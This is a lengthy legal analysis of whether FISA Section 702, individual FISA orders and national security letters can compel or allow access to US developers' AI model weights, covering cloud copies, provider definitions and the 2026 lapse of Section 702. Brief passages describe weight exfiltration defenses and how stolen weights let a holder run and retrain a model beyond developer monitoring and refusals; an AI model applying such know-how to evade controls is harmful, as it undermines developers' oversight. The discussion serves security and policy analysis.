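# Whether FISA orders and national security letters can reach a US developer's AI model weights

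## What model weights are and how foreign intelligence surveillance law works

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the main US statute on surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Several other statutes let the FBI demand certain customer records through national security letters. The question is whether any of these statutes could require a US developer to hand over its weights, or let an agency copy them without the developer's consent. Congress wrote FISA with telephone lines and embassies in mind, and its opening definitions do not mention AI. The answer therefore depends on older, more general terms such as "communication" and "foreign power", and on what a weights file is and who holds it.

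### The weights file and its copies

A large language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting each one slightly to improve the model's output. The developer saves the weights in one or more files, and anyone with those files, suitable computers and the right software can run the model. The files contain no customer list or log of conversations, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.

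The files are large but manageable. The research organization RAND (2024) put the weights of the most advanced models in the terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected them to grow substantially. Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and takes up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). That file uses a little over half a byte per weight. At two bytes per weight, another common format, it would take up 5.6 terabytes. The leading US developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so these figures give only the order of magnitude.

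A file the size of the Kimi K3 model's weights fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Because weights are so large, developers can make them harder to send out unnoticed by limiting how fast data can leave their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this so that an attempt to send out the weights would be slow and would show up as unusual traffic.

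A copy of the weights has to be present wherever the model runs. Some developers, including Google, own large data centers. Others rent much of their capacity. Anthropic, for example, has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models, and may then hold copies that the developers cannot access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells such access through a service called Bedrock. According to the AWS documentation page *Data protection*, Amazon keeps one account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available. After a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's "inference and training software" into those accounts, which the Bedrock team owns and runs and the developer cannot access. The page does not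 name the weights, but a model cannot run without them.

Some of these copies are abroad. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) explains that Bedrock customers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can confine their requests to one chosen region or to the European Union. Processing requests in the EU requires a working copy of the model there. A government that wanted the weights might therefore approach the developer, a US cloud company or the operator of a data center in another country, and the law does not treat all three the same way.

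One reason a government might want a model's weights, rather than buy access to the running model, is to escape the developer's control. A customer who uses a model over the internet sends every request to the developer or its host, which can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Someone with the weights faces none of these controls. RAND judged it "eminently feasible" to use stolen weights without restrictions or monitoring. This requires only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which an expert might infer from the weights. Running a model was cheap even in 2024, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Training cost far more, with RAND citing figures of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

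An intelligence service might also want a model's weights for the sake of secrecy. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that people who run a model on their own machines need not share their data with its developer. Outsiders also find it harder to monitor what they do. This matters a lot to an intelligence service, whose questions are often as sensitive as the answers. The service could also retrain the model to remove its refusals, or test it for weaknesses without being observed. However, a single copy becomes outdated as the developer releases better models, while an agency with an ordinary contract gets the new ones too.

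### FISA, its court and the ordinary warrant

Congress passed FISA after Senate investigators found that the executive branch had for years watched Americans without warrants because of their political views. The Supreme Court had already required a judge's approval for surveillance in domestic security cases, but it had expressly left open whether foreign intelligence surveillance also needed it. FISA filled that gap with a statutory procedure, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts. Under this procedure, government lawyers apply to a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), and can appeal denials to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR).

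At first the FISC dealt only with electronic surveillance, such as wiretaps. Congress later added physical searches, devices that record who is in contact with whom, and demands for business records. In 2008 it added Section 702, which allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that Section 702 lapsed in June 2026 but that collection under it continues.

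Like an ordinary criminal warrant, an order from the FISC requires a judge to find probable cause before the government acts. For a criminal warrant, the police must show that a search will probably turn up evidence of a crime. A FISA surveillance order instead requires the government to show that the target is probably a foreign power or an agent of one, and is probably using, or about to use, the line, account or place to be monitored. The government doesn't have to show that it will find evidence of a crime, though the definition of an agent includes criminal conduct when the target is an American.

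The second difference is secrecy. Judges hear applications for both criminal warrants and FISA orders without the other side present, but a person searched under a criminal warrant usually receives a copy of it and a list of what the officers took, and can contest the search if a prosecution follows. The target of a FISA order ordinarily learns of it only if the government means to use the results in a legal proceeding. Few rulings are published, either. From 1978 to 2001 the FISC issued more than 14,000 orders but only one public opinion (Donohue 2021, *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*). By early 2021 the public could read eighty-eight opinions from the two courts. The lack of a published ruling on AI models is therefore weak evidence that no judge has considered them.

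A national security letter is a written demand from the FBI for limited kinds of customer records, such as a subscriber's name and address. The FBI issues it without a judge's approval, under statutes separate from FISA, and it usually forbids the recipient to tell anyone about it. It is more like a subpoena than a warrant because the recipient gathers the records and hands them over, and agents do not search the premises or intercept communications. A recipient who objects can challenge it in an ordinary federal court.

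### The terms on which the law turns

FISA's main definitions are in section 1801 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. They determine whom the government may watch and for what purpose.

A **US person** is a citizen, a permanent resident, an unincorporated association with a substantial number of such members, or a corporation "which is incorporated in the United States". A company's status depends on where it is incorporated, regardless of the nationality of its shareholders or staff. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) records that the company is a Delaware corporation, so it counts as a US person. A subsidiary incorporated under Irish law would not qualify, even if a US company owned all of it. The definition also excludes a company that is itself a foreign government, a faction of a foreign nation, or a body that a foreign government openly acknowledges it controls.

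A **foreign power** is any of seven things:

1. a foreign government or any component of one, whether or not the United States recognizes it;
2. a faction of a foreign nation, not substantially composed of US persons;
3. an entity that a foreign government openly acknowledges it directs and controls;
4. a group engaged in, or preparing for, international terrorism;
5. a foreign-based political organization, not substantially composed of US persons;
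6. an entity that a foreign government directs and controls, openly or not;
7. an entity, not substantially composed of US persons, engaged in the international proliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

An ordinary private company is not on the list, even if it is foreign. A US corporation that a foreign government secretly controls is a foreign power under the sixth item, but it remains a US person because the exclusion in the definition of US person covers only the first three items.

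The definition of an **agent of a foreign power** is much stricter for US persons than for others. A foreigner qualifies simply by acting in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power. A US person must in most cases be knowingly involved in something criminal or close to it, such as secret intelligence gathering for a foreign power that breaks or may break US criminal law, sabotage, international terrorism, or knowingly helping someone else do any of these. Entering the country under a false identity on a foreign power's behalf also counts. Donohue describes the standard for US persons as requiring evidence of criminality on a par with criminal law. Since the statute's definition of "person" includes corporations, a company can in principle be an agent too, but it would have to meet the same test, which does not include doing business with foreigners or building something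 that foreign governments want.

There are two kinds of **foreign intelligence information**. The first relates to the ability of the United States to protect itself against attack by a foreign power or its agent, sabotage, international terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, foreign spying, and international drug trafficking, which Congress added in 2024. The second is information "with respect to a foreign power or foreign territory" that relates to national defense, security or foreign affairs. Information that concerns a US person must be *necessary* to these ends, not just related to them. Both definitions depend on what the information is about and what the government needs it for, not how it is stored, so a computer file gets no special treatment.

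Under FISA, the **contents** of a communication include any information about its "existence, substance, purport, or meaning" and about the identity of the parties to it. The bare fact that two people exchanged an email is therefore "contents" under FISA, whereas ordinary wiretap law limits the word to what the message conveys. The FISA definition applies only to communications, so it does not cover everything that a computer holds.

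### Minimization

Surveillance of a foreign target also picks up information about Americans who are in touch with that target. FISA therefore requires minimization procedures, which the Attorney General adopts and the government submits to the FISC with its application. The procedures must be reasonably designed to limit how much nonpublic information about US persons the agencies acquire and keep, and to prevent them from sharing it, as far as is "consistent with the need" for foreign intelligence. If an agency needs the information for foreign intelligence, the procedures will generally let it keep and share it.

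An agency may not circulate information unrelated to the listed threats in a way that identifies a US person, unless that person consents or the identity is necessary to understand the intelligence or judge its importance. Agencies may keep evidence of a crime and give it to law enforcement. The Attorney General can authorize, without a court, a narrow class of surveillance aimed at channels that only foreign powers use. If this surveillance picks up a US person's communication, the government may not use or disclose it, or keep it for more than 72 hours, unless it has a court order or someone's life or safety is threatened.

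These protections extend to companies, since companies can be US persons and a firm's trade secrets are on their face nonpublic information about it. Minimization restricts how an agency handles material collected under another provision, but does not expand what the government may collect.

### Four questions to put to any surveillance power

The reach of a surveillance power depends on whom the government may target, whom it can order to help, what it may take, and what it must show and to whom. As an ordinary example, suppose a foreign intelligence officer works in Washington, posing as a trade consultant, and has an email account with a US provider.

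The target is the officer, a foreigner acting in the United States as the employee of a foreign power. The provider has done nothing wrong and is not a target, but it holds the officer's mail, and the government can get an order directing it to help. The government may take the officer's communications as the order describes them, which means the messages, the fact that they exist, and the names of their senders and recipients. If the officer attaches a document to a message, the government gets the document too, whoever owns it.

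The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) sets out what the government must show. With the Attorney General's approval, a federal officer submits a sworn application that identifies or describes the target. The application gives the facts behind the belief that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account. It also states what information the government seeks, for how long, and the minimization procedures it will follow. A FISC judge then decides whether there is probable cause. If an American friend has written to the target about a family illness, the minimization procedures limit what the agency may do with that letter.

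Small changes in the facts can change which rules apply. If the officer goes home and uses the same account from there, the government can use Section 702 procedures while the existing court approval lasts, without a judge ruling on the officer individually. If the FBI wants only the name on the account, a national security letter certified by a senior FBI official may be enough. If the government wants to read the American friend's own account, it has to show that the friend is knowingly working for the foreign power or otherwise fits the stricter definition.

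A demand for model weights looks different from a demand for email. An email provider stores other people's correspondence, which the government wants to read for what it reveals about a foreign power. A developer's weights are its own product, they are stored whether or not anyone sends them anywhere, and an agency would want them mainly to run the model.

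## Section 702: who may be targeted and what may be collected

Section 702 reaches far more people than any other part of FISA and requires less of the government for each of them, so it is the first authority to consider as a legal route to a developer's weights. The statute lapsed in June 2026, but its rules still bind the agencies until the FISA court's last annual approval expires.

### From yearly certification to delivery

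The process begins with a certification, in which the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence set out the kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies mean to collect over the coming year. It does not list targets. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) gives four topics that the FISC has approved: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade. AI is not among them, so an agency that wanted to collect on a foreign model would have to do so under one of the four, most plausibly the first.

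The government sends the FISC the certification and its procedures for choosing targets, for minimization and for searching the collected data. A judge decides whether these satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and also considers how well the agencies have followed earlier procedures. The judge does not rule on individual targets. In February 2025 the court refused the first version of the drug certification because the procedures of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA did not spell out FISA's "necessary" test for information about US persons. The government amended the procedures and won approval in April. The test also benefits an American developer whose files are collected.

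The NSA or the FBI then chooses a target. The agency must reasonably believe that the target is not a US person, is outside the United States, and is likely to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information of a certified kind. It must write down the facts behind that belief, and a Justice Department team later reviews every NSA targeting decision. No judge has to find probable cause, and the target does not have to be a foreign power or an agent of one. A target can be an organization, so a foreign AI laboratory could be a target.

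Next the agency "tasks" a selector, an identifier such as a phone number or email address that the target uses. The procedures apply to each selector separately and cover everyone who uses it. If an American colleague shares the account, the agency cannot treat it as if only the foreigner used it.

Finally, the government serves a directive on a company that can supply the target's communications. Congress widened the class of companies that can receive directives in 2024. In downstream collection, the government gives the selector to the company that runs the account, such as an email or cloud provider, which hands over the material. In upstream collection, the companies that run the internet's main cables and switches help the NSA pick out traffic to or from the selector as it passes. Downstream collection would be much more useful for obtaining a model file of several terabytes, because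 the provider may hold a complete stored copy and the keys to decrypt it. In upstream collection, the NSA would have to capture hours of traffic without gaps, and companies now encrypt most of what they send over the cables.

ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than the 291,824 in 2024. The agencies count each selector as a separate target until they learn that two belong to the same user, and a single target can be a whole organization, so the figure is not a count of individual people. The published totals do not separate companies from individuals. Individual court orders based on probable cause covered far fewer targets, an estimated 606 in 2025.

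### The limits on targets

Section 1881a(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code sets the limits that matter most for a US developer. The government may not intentionally target anyone "known at the time of acquisition to be located in the United States". This applies regardless of nationality, so it protects a Chinese or French engineer working in San Francisco as much as a citizen. The government also may not intentionally target "a United States person reasonably believed to be located outside the United States". Together, these rules mean that the government may not use Section 702 to target a company incorporated in the United States, wherever it is located. To target a US person abroad, the government needs an individual court order under other provisions.

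An agency might try to get around this by targeting a foreigner who is close to the developer. Under the statute's ban on reverse targeting, the government may not target someone abroad "if the purpose of such acquisition is to target a particular, known person" whom it reasonably believes to be in the United States. For example, a Canadian engineer who works for a California developer from Toronto is a foreigner abroad, so the first two rules offer no protection. But the NSA would break the rule against reverse targeting if it tasked the engineer's account to get at the employer's weights.

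This is the weakest of the limits because it depends on the agency's purpose. An agency with a real interest in the engineer, perhaps as an adviser to a foreign ministry, could lawfully monitor the account and would then receive whatever the employer sent there. The main evidence of purpose is the agency's own written explanation. Justice Department reviewers can question that explanation, but the developer will almost certainly never see it.

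The government also may not intentionally acquire a communication when it knows that the sender and all the intended recipients are in the United States. This rule depends on where the people are, not on the data's route, so a file sent from San Francisco to New York through a cable in Canada is still domestic.

The government also may not collect messages that only refer to a target and are neither to nor from one. The NSA used to collect such messages upstream but stopped in 2017. Congress then left a procedure for resuming the collection, but abolished that procedure in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA therefore cannot use Section 702 to scan passing traffic for anything that looks like a model file, or for files that mention a particular lab. It has to start from a selector that a foreign target uses.

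The last limit requires the collection to comply with the Fourth Amendment. The other five contain the word "intentionally", so an honest mistake about where someone is does not by itself violate them. The agencies must report such mistakes to the FISC, which can order them to delete what they collected.

### Whether weights are communications

The common argument that Section 702 cannot reach model weights because they are not communications is weak as a general rule. It has some merit for weights stored on a developer's own disks, since a file that nobody has sent to anyone is not a message.

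The federal wiretap law, from which Section 702 borrows one of its categories of provider, defines "electronic communication" very broadly. Under 18 U.S.C. 2510(12), it is "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or a similar system. The exceptions, which include phone calls and signals from tracking devices, do not help a developer. The definition does not require that a person read the data or that two people be in conversation. When a developer uploads a weights file to a cloud company, or copies it from one data center to another, it transfers data over a wire, and that transfer is hard to distinguish from any other electronic communication.

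The power is not confined to messages either. Section 1881a(a) of the U.S. Code authorizes targeting people abroad "to acquire foreign intelligence information", and that phrase has no exception for stored files. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites Apple's transparency report, which lists photos and device backups in the cloud among the things that a FISA order can require, and infers that the government could demand the same material under Section 702, at least where the provider holds the keys. The inference seems sound, although Apple's list covers FISA orders in general. It is relevant to weights because a device backup, like a weights file, is not a message to anyone.

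The argument holds only for weights that never leave the developer's own machines. Few commercial models qualify, because so many run on rented machines. A developer that relied on the argument would lose its protection the first time it moved the file. The rule on targets is a better defense because it depends on whose account the government is collecting from, not on what the file is or whether it has moved.

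Even the broader half of the definition of foreign intelligence information is another obstacle, because an American company's model is not ordinarily information about a foreign power or foreign territory. This obstacle is weaker than the rule on targets, because an agency could argue that it can learn something about foreigners from a model they hold.

### Three places a model file might be

The government can serve a directive on a US cloud company that stores a US developer's weights, but a directive only helps it collect on a target, and here it has none. The developer is a US person, Americans use the account, and an upload from the developer's office to an American data center is wholly domestic. The copies that Amazon holds in its own accounts for its Bedrock service are no easier to reach, because Amazon is also a US corporation. If one of the developer's foreign customers is a target,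 the government may be able to collect that customer's requests to the model and the model's replies, but these do not include the weights.

The position changes if a laboratory incorporated and staffed in another country keeps its weights in an account with the same US cloud company. The lab is neither a US person nor in the United States. Its account has an identifier that the government can task, and the government can issue a directive to the provider. Storing the weights on US servers does not protect the lab, because Congress wrote Section 702 to reach foreigners' data on American systems.

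The agency would still need a foreign intelligence purpose that fits an approved certification. A lab that builds models for its country's army, or takes instructions from a ministry, fits easily under "foreign governments and related entities", but a private company that sells a writing assistant does so poorly. The agency might argue that a sufficiently capable model bears on national defense regardless of who owns it, and no published ruling settles whether the FISC would accept that argument.

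This test applies to the target and the account, not to each file. Once the agency has good grounds for tasking the account, it can receive what the provider holds in it, which could include the weights. Minimization then gives the lab little protection, because the lab is not a US person.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden issued in 2022, gives foreign companies some protection. ODNI lists it among the safeguards that agencies must apply in addition to the statute. The order forbids collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but it allows collecting them to protect national security. An agency could therefore lawfully copy a foreign lab's model to find out what a foreign military can do with it, but not to help an American competitor.

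Encryption can also be a practical obstacle. If a lab encrypts its stored files with keys that only it holds, the provider can hand over only encrypted files that the government cannot use. Protecting the weights this way is harder when the lab runs its model on the provider's machines, because those machines have to decrypt the weights to use them. Some foreign developers publish their weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3, so an agency can download them without relying on Section 702.

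Section 702 therefore best fits a foreign lab that stores its weights with a US provider. The weights belong to the target and are in its account, and an American company can deliver them. The more difficult case for an American developer is when it sends its own weights abroad.

Suppose a US developer sends a model file to a defense contractor in another country, and the NSA has already tasked the contractor's account. The government may collect what the target receives, even though the sender is an American company in California. The rule on domestic communications does not apply because the recipient is abroad. This collection is called "incidental" because the American party is not the target, but it need not be accidental or unusual.

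A file of several terabytes is too large to email, so whether the agency can collect it depends largely on how it is transferred. If the developer copies the file into the contractor's own storage account with a US provider, the agency can collect it by tasking that account. If the contractor downloads the file from the developer's account, the agency still cannot target the developer's account. It would have to intercept the transfer or collect the copy from wherever the contractor stores it. If that copy is on a foreign company's machines abroad, there may be no US provider to serve with a directive.

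The developer keeps some protection after collection. If the NSA tasked the contractor in order to obtain the weights, the collection was unlawful. If it had a genuine interest in the contractor, the minimization procedures still apply to the developer's file. An analyst who searched for the file by the developer's name would be making a US person query, which the agency must record and which must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The agency could reasonably argue for keeping the file on the ground that it shows what a foreign military supplier has acquired. It would have a much weaker argument for running the model in its own work, because it would struggle to call its copy necessary if it could buy access from the developer.

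### The lapse of June 2026 and the fight over renewal

When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it set the law to expire on April 20, 2026. On March 17, 2026, the FISC issued an opinion and order renewing the program, reportedly for a year. Congress meanwhile could not agree on terms and put off the expiry with short extensions. At the end of April, the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and one of the program's main critics in the Senate, was planning for another 45 days of debate (*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*).

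Congress did not reach a deal in that time. Bullis (2026) reported in *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* that seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on a bipartisan renewal plan. The House then failed to pass even a brief extension. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* that a dispute over who should be acting head of the intelligence agencies made agreement harder. On June 12, Section 702 lapsed for the first time when the sunset clause repealed all of Title VII of FISA, which also contains the companion provisions on Americans abroad.

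Collection continued because of a transition rule in the 2008 act that created Section 702. Under that rule, any order, authorization or directive already in force "shall continue in effect" until it expires. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FISC continues to oversee the program in the meantime, and that companies that comply remain protected from lawsuits. Some lawmakers feared that companies would still refuse to comply and go to court. People on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail, according to McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

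They had a precedent from 2008, when a provider resisted a directive under the Protect America Act, a temporary forerunner of Section 702 that had expired. That act had a similar transition rule, and the FISC held that the directive was still valid and that the court could still enforce it. The appeals court affirmed without discussing whether the FISC still had jurisdiction.

The public cannot confirm when the present approval ends because the March 2026 order is secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, has calculated that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, one year after the order. That date is consistent with lawmakers' statements and the statute's one-year maximum.

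The opinion's secrecy is also in dispute. In a June 3 letter to colleagues, Wyden (2026) wrote that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and that the administration had refused a request from the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders to publish it by May 15. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reported that the court had ordered the agencies to re-engineer the filter tools they use on collected data so that the tools follow the rules on searching for Americans' information. A US developer whose file the government had collected incidentally would therefore be relying on rules that the agencies had reportedly failed to follow.

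Since 2024 the government has had 180 days to review significant FISC opinions for release. It met that deadline for the opinion of March 18, 2025, which ODNI (2025) published 178 days later, on September 12. The deadline for the 2026 opinion passed in mid-September. In late October, Laperruque (2026) argued in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration was breaking the law by withholding the opinion. EPIC, a privacy group, sued for a copy on November 24.

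Supporters of Section 702 want to restore it before the new Congress meets. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked for this in a joint letter. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, has described a plan to attach renewal to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress nearly always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) attributes the hurry to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, expects "a very different 702" if the question waits until next year. More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep renewal out of the defense bill and to require a warrant before agencies search the collected data for Americans'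 communications. As of December 4, the final text of the defense bill was not yet available to confirm whether it includes renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

The bills that the Congressional Research Service describes are unlikely to change whom the government may target. H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 as it stood. S. 3893 would require a warrant for searches about US persons and narrow the class of companies that must assist. The warrant requirement would help a US developer whose file the government had collected incidentally, if the analyst searched for it by the company's name, but it would not help a foreign lab.

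A permanent lapse would matter more to the foreign lab. Once the current approval expires, the government would generally need an individual Title I order for the electronic surveillance it now conducts under Section 702. Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary, but an executive order cannot repeal FISA's requirements for surveillance inside the United States. The government could probably meet the Title I test for a lab that a foreign state directs and controls, but usually not for an ordinary private lab abroad.

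## Which companies can be ordered to assist, and whether AI developers are among them

Section 702 bars the government from targeting a US developer, but the government might be able to order the developer to help collect a foreign customer's communications. The government can serve such an order, called a directive, only on an "electronic communication service provider". Whether a company that runs a chatbot qualifies depends on the definition of that term, which Congress widened in 2024 after another company refused a directive and won in court.

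### The definition before and after 2024

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for this part of FISA list six classes of provider, lettered A to F. Congress added class E in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also renewed Section 702. The other five date from 2008.

| Class | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Telecommunications carriers | A phone company |
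| B | Providers of an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive communications | An email service |
| C | Providers of a remote computing service, which offers the public computer storage or processing | A cloud storage company |
| D | Other communication service providers with access to communications in transit or in storage | A firm that offers storage only to certain kinds of customer |
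| E (new in 2024) | Other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could do so | Reportedly, certain data centers |
| F | Officers, employees and agents of all these and, since 2024, their "custodians" | An engineer at any of these companies |

Class E has four exceptions, for entities that serve primarily as a public accommodation (such as a hotel), a dwelling, a community facility (such as a library or hospital), or a food service establishment. The drafters added these after lawyers criticized an earlier version of the text, according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), given to the Senate Judiciary Committee by the director of the Brennan Center's national security program. There is no exception for offices, shops, software companies or data centers.

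Class E is much wider than class D. A company falls into class D only if it provides a *communication* service and has access to the communications themselves. Class E covers a company that provides any kind of service and has access to equipment that is used, or only "may be used", for communications. The company that refused the directive won because it met neither requirement of class D, and Congress then left both out of class E.

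### The company that refused a directive

The government issued the directive under the yearly certifications that the FISC approved in April 2022. The directive required the company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect from selectors that the government would name from time to time. The company asked the FISC to modify or set aside the directive. It accepted that it was a covered provider for some of its services, but not for the one in dispute.

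The published opinions black out the company's name and the service. *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage described the service as "certain data centers for cloud computing" (*Charlie Savage's Twitter Archive*, 2024), but the government has not confirmed this.

Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled for the company in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022). He decided that the court had to look at each service separately, so a company can be a covered provider for its email but not for another product. The test for class B was whether the service gave users the ability to send or receive communications. Contreras found that it did not, citing rulings about cell phones, which let people use a communication service but do not provide one.

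The government argued, as a fallback, that the company belonged to class D. Contreras read "other communication service provider" in light of the three classes listed before it and concluded that a company had to offer something similar to them. He gave the example of a firm that provides storage or processing only to particular types of customers, and so falls outside class C, which requires a service to the public. The disputed service was not similar enough, and the company also lacked the necessary access to communications. The government had said it needed the company's help to get "critical foreign intelligence". Contreras replied that if it wanted broader directives, "its recourse is with Congress", and modified the directive to exclude the service.

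The FISCR affirmed the decision in 2023. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *FISC-R Rules that Unnamed Company Is Not Subject to FISA Section 702* (2023), the court gave "access" a technical meaning, drawing on a Supreme Court computer crime case in which the word meant entering a computer system or a part of it, such as its files. On this reading, a landlord with a key to the server room does not have access to the emails on the servers.

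Two other points in the rulings bear on AI companies. The FISCR observed that courts had extended class B over the years from phone companies and email services to web hosts, social networks, and cruise ships and car companies that offered communications as a sideline. A product that did not exist in 2008 can therefore qualify. Both courts noted that Congress had used broader language about assistance elsewhere. The published opinions black out the examples, but ZwillGen points to the rules for individual FISA orders, which let a judge require help from any "specified person". A company outside the Section 702 definition may still have to help under such an order.

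### The promise of narrow use

The Biden administration accepted the invitation to go to Congress. Because the type of provider was classified, the drafters used wording broad enough to hide it. Goitein told the Senate committee that the text covers grocery stores, barber shops, gyms, places of worship and office landlords, because they provide some service and have access to phones or computers. The House saw the amendment three days before it voted. The Record reported that the dispute over the amendment almost derailed the whole bill.

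Garland (2024), then Attorney General, answered the critics in a letter to Senate leaders, which said that the change was technical and "narrowly tailored". He attached a letter from the Justice Department's head of legislative affairs. The department promised to use the new definition "exclusively" for the type of service in the court case, and said that the number of companies providing that service was "extremely small". It also promised to name those companies to Congress in a classified appendix and to report every six months on any use of the new definition. It pointed out that the change did not affect who could be a target, so surveillance of an American church or newspaper remained illegal.

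Garland also presented the amendment as a response to the FISC's "identification of a need for a legislative fix". In the published text of the 2022 opinion, Contreras told the government it could take its case to Congress but did not say that the law needed fixing.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that the definition was intended to be narrow and that the committee would work to limit it to the disputed service in the next intelligence authorization bill. Restore the Fourth's *Scope of FISA Sec 702 ECSP Provision Narrowed but Remains Classified* objected that the resulting draft still kept the type of provider secret. Congress passed the annual defense bill that December without the draft provision, reportedly after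 lawmakers disagreed over whether to proceed (Nextgov/FCW, *Congress approves 2025 NDAA with important cyber provisions*, 2024). Warner's spokesperson told The Intercept (2024) that the senator would keep trying. The definition still had its 2024 wording when the government printed the Code in April 2026.

The promise is therefore all that keeps class E narrow, and it is weak protection because, as Goitein notes, it does not bind the current administration or any later one. Outsiders can't check whether the government is keeping it, because the list of companies is classified. A company challenging a directive could show a court Warner's statement, but he made it twelve days after the act became law, and the FISC decided the 2022 case on the words of the statute. That approach helped the company in 2022, but it would help the government in a dispute over class E.

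Two proposals from 2026 would undo the change. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which Ron Wyden and three other senators introduced in March, would repeal the expanded definition and extend Section 702 for four years. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026), Representative Andy Biggs's substitute for the main renewal bill, would delete class E at the end of 2026. Until then, it would limit class E directives to the type of service in the court case. It would also give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to review whether that type of service could be made public. Neither proposal became law before Section 702 lapsed in June.

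### Whether a chatbot company is a provider

The wording of class E covers almost any AI company. A firm that runs a chatbot provides a service, and it has access to servers that store what its users type. But if the government keeps its promise, it will apply class E to such a firm only if the firm also runs the kind of service in the court case. Otherwise, the firm could be ordered to assist only if it fit one of the older classes.

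FISA defines classes B and C using definitions from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. Part of that law, the Stored Communications Act, governs how police get emails and files from the companies that hold them. If an AI company is a provider under the 1986 law, it is very likely one under FISA too.

Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the 1986 law covers AI companies. Under this reading, a user's prompts and the model's responses are "contents" of electronic communications, and a company that receives and stores them is a provider of an electronic communication service, a remote computing service, or both.

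For the first step, Pfefferkorn cites a paper by Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law. They use the legislative history of the 1986 law to argue that a prompt counts as contents "even if there is no second party or communicant". Pfefferkorn adds that courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, even though a computer is on the other end. Courts have disagreed about which parts of that traffic are contents, but search queries and web form entries have qualified. A prompt is very similar to a search query, so this step seems sound.

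The second step is harder, at least for class B. Someone who types a question into a chatbot is writing to the company itself, like a shopper filling in a store's online order form. The company receives the message, but it is less clear that it provides a service for sending messages. The FISC's 2022 opinion quoted another court's view that the class "most naturally describes network service providers". It also cited a ruling on the rental site Airbnb, whose users could write to each other directly. A chatbot would resemble Airbnb in this respect only if it had a shared conversation feature.

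Class C is a better fit. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a network. A chatbot company processes the text that users send it and usually stores their past conversations, as does a company that sells access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Salgado and Pell argue that AI companies belong at least in this class. A developer that sells its API only to selected businesses could still fall in class D, even if it argues that it does not serve the public, because the FISC's example of a class D provider was a firm of that kind. By this reasoning, a developer that only published its weights for others to run would not be a provider, because it would not handle or store anyone's prompts.

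There is some evidence that the federal government agrees. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn wrote about a search warrant Homeland Security Investigations had obtained for OpenAI's records. The agents did not know who their suspect was, but they knew of a prompt the suspect had given ChatGPT and wanted the account behind it. The affidavit relied on the Stored Communications Act, citing its provisions on both communication services and remote computing services without choosing between them. The FBI has also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. That warrant is under seal, so its legal basis is unknown.

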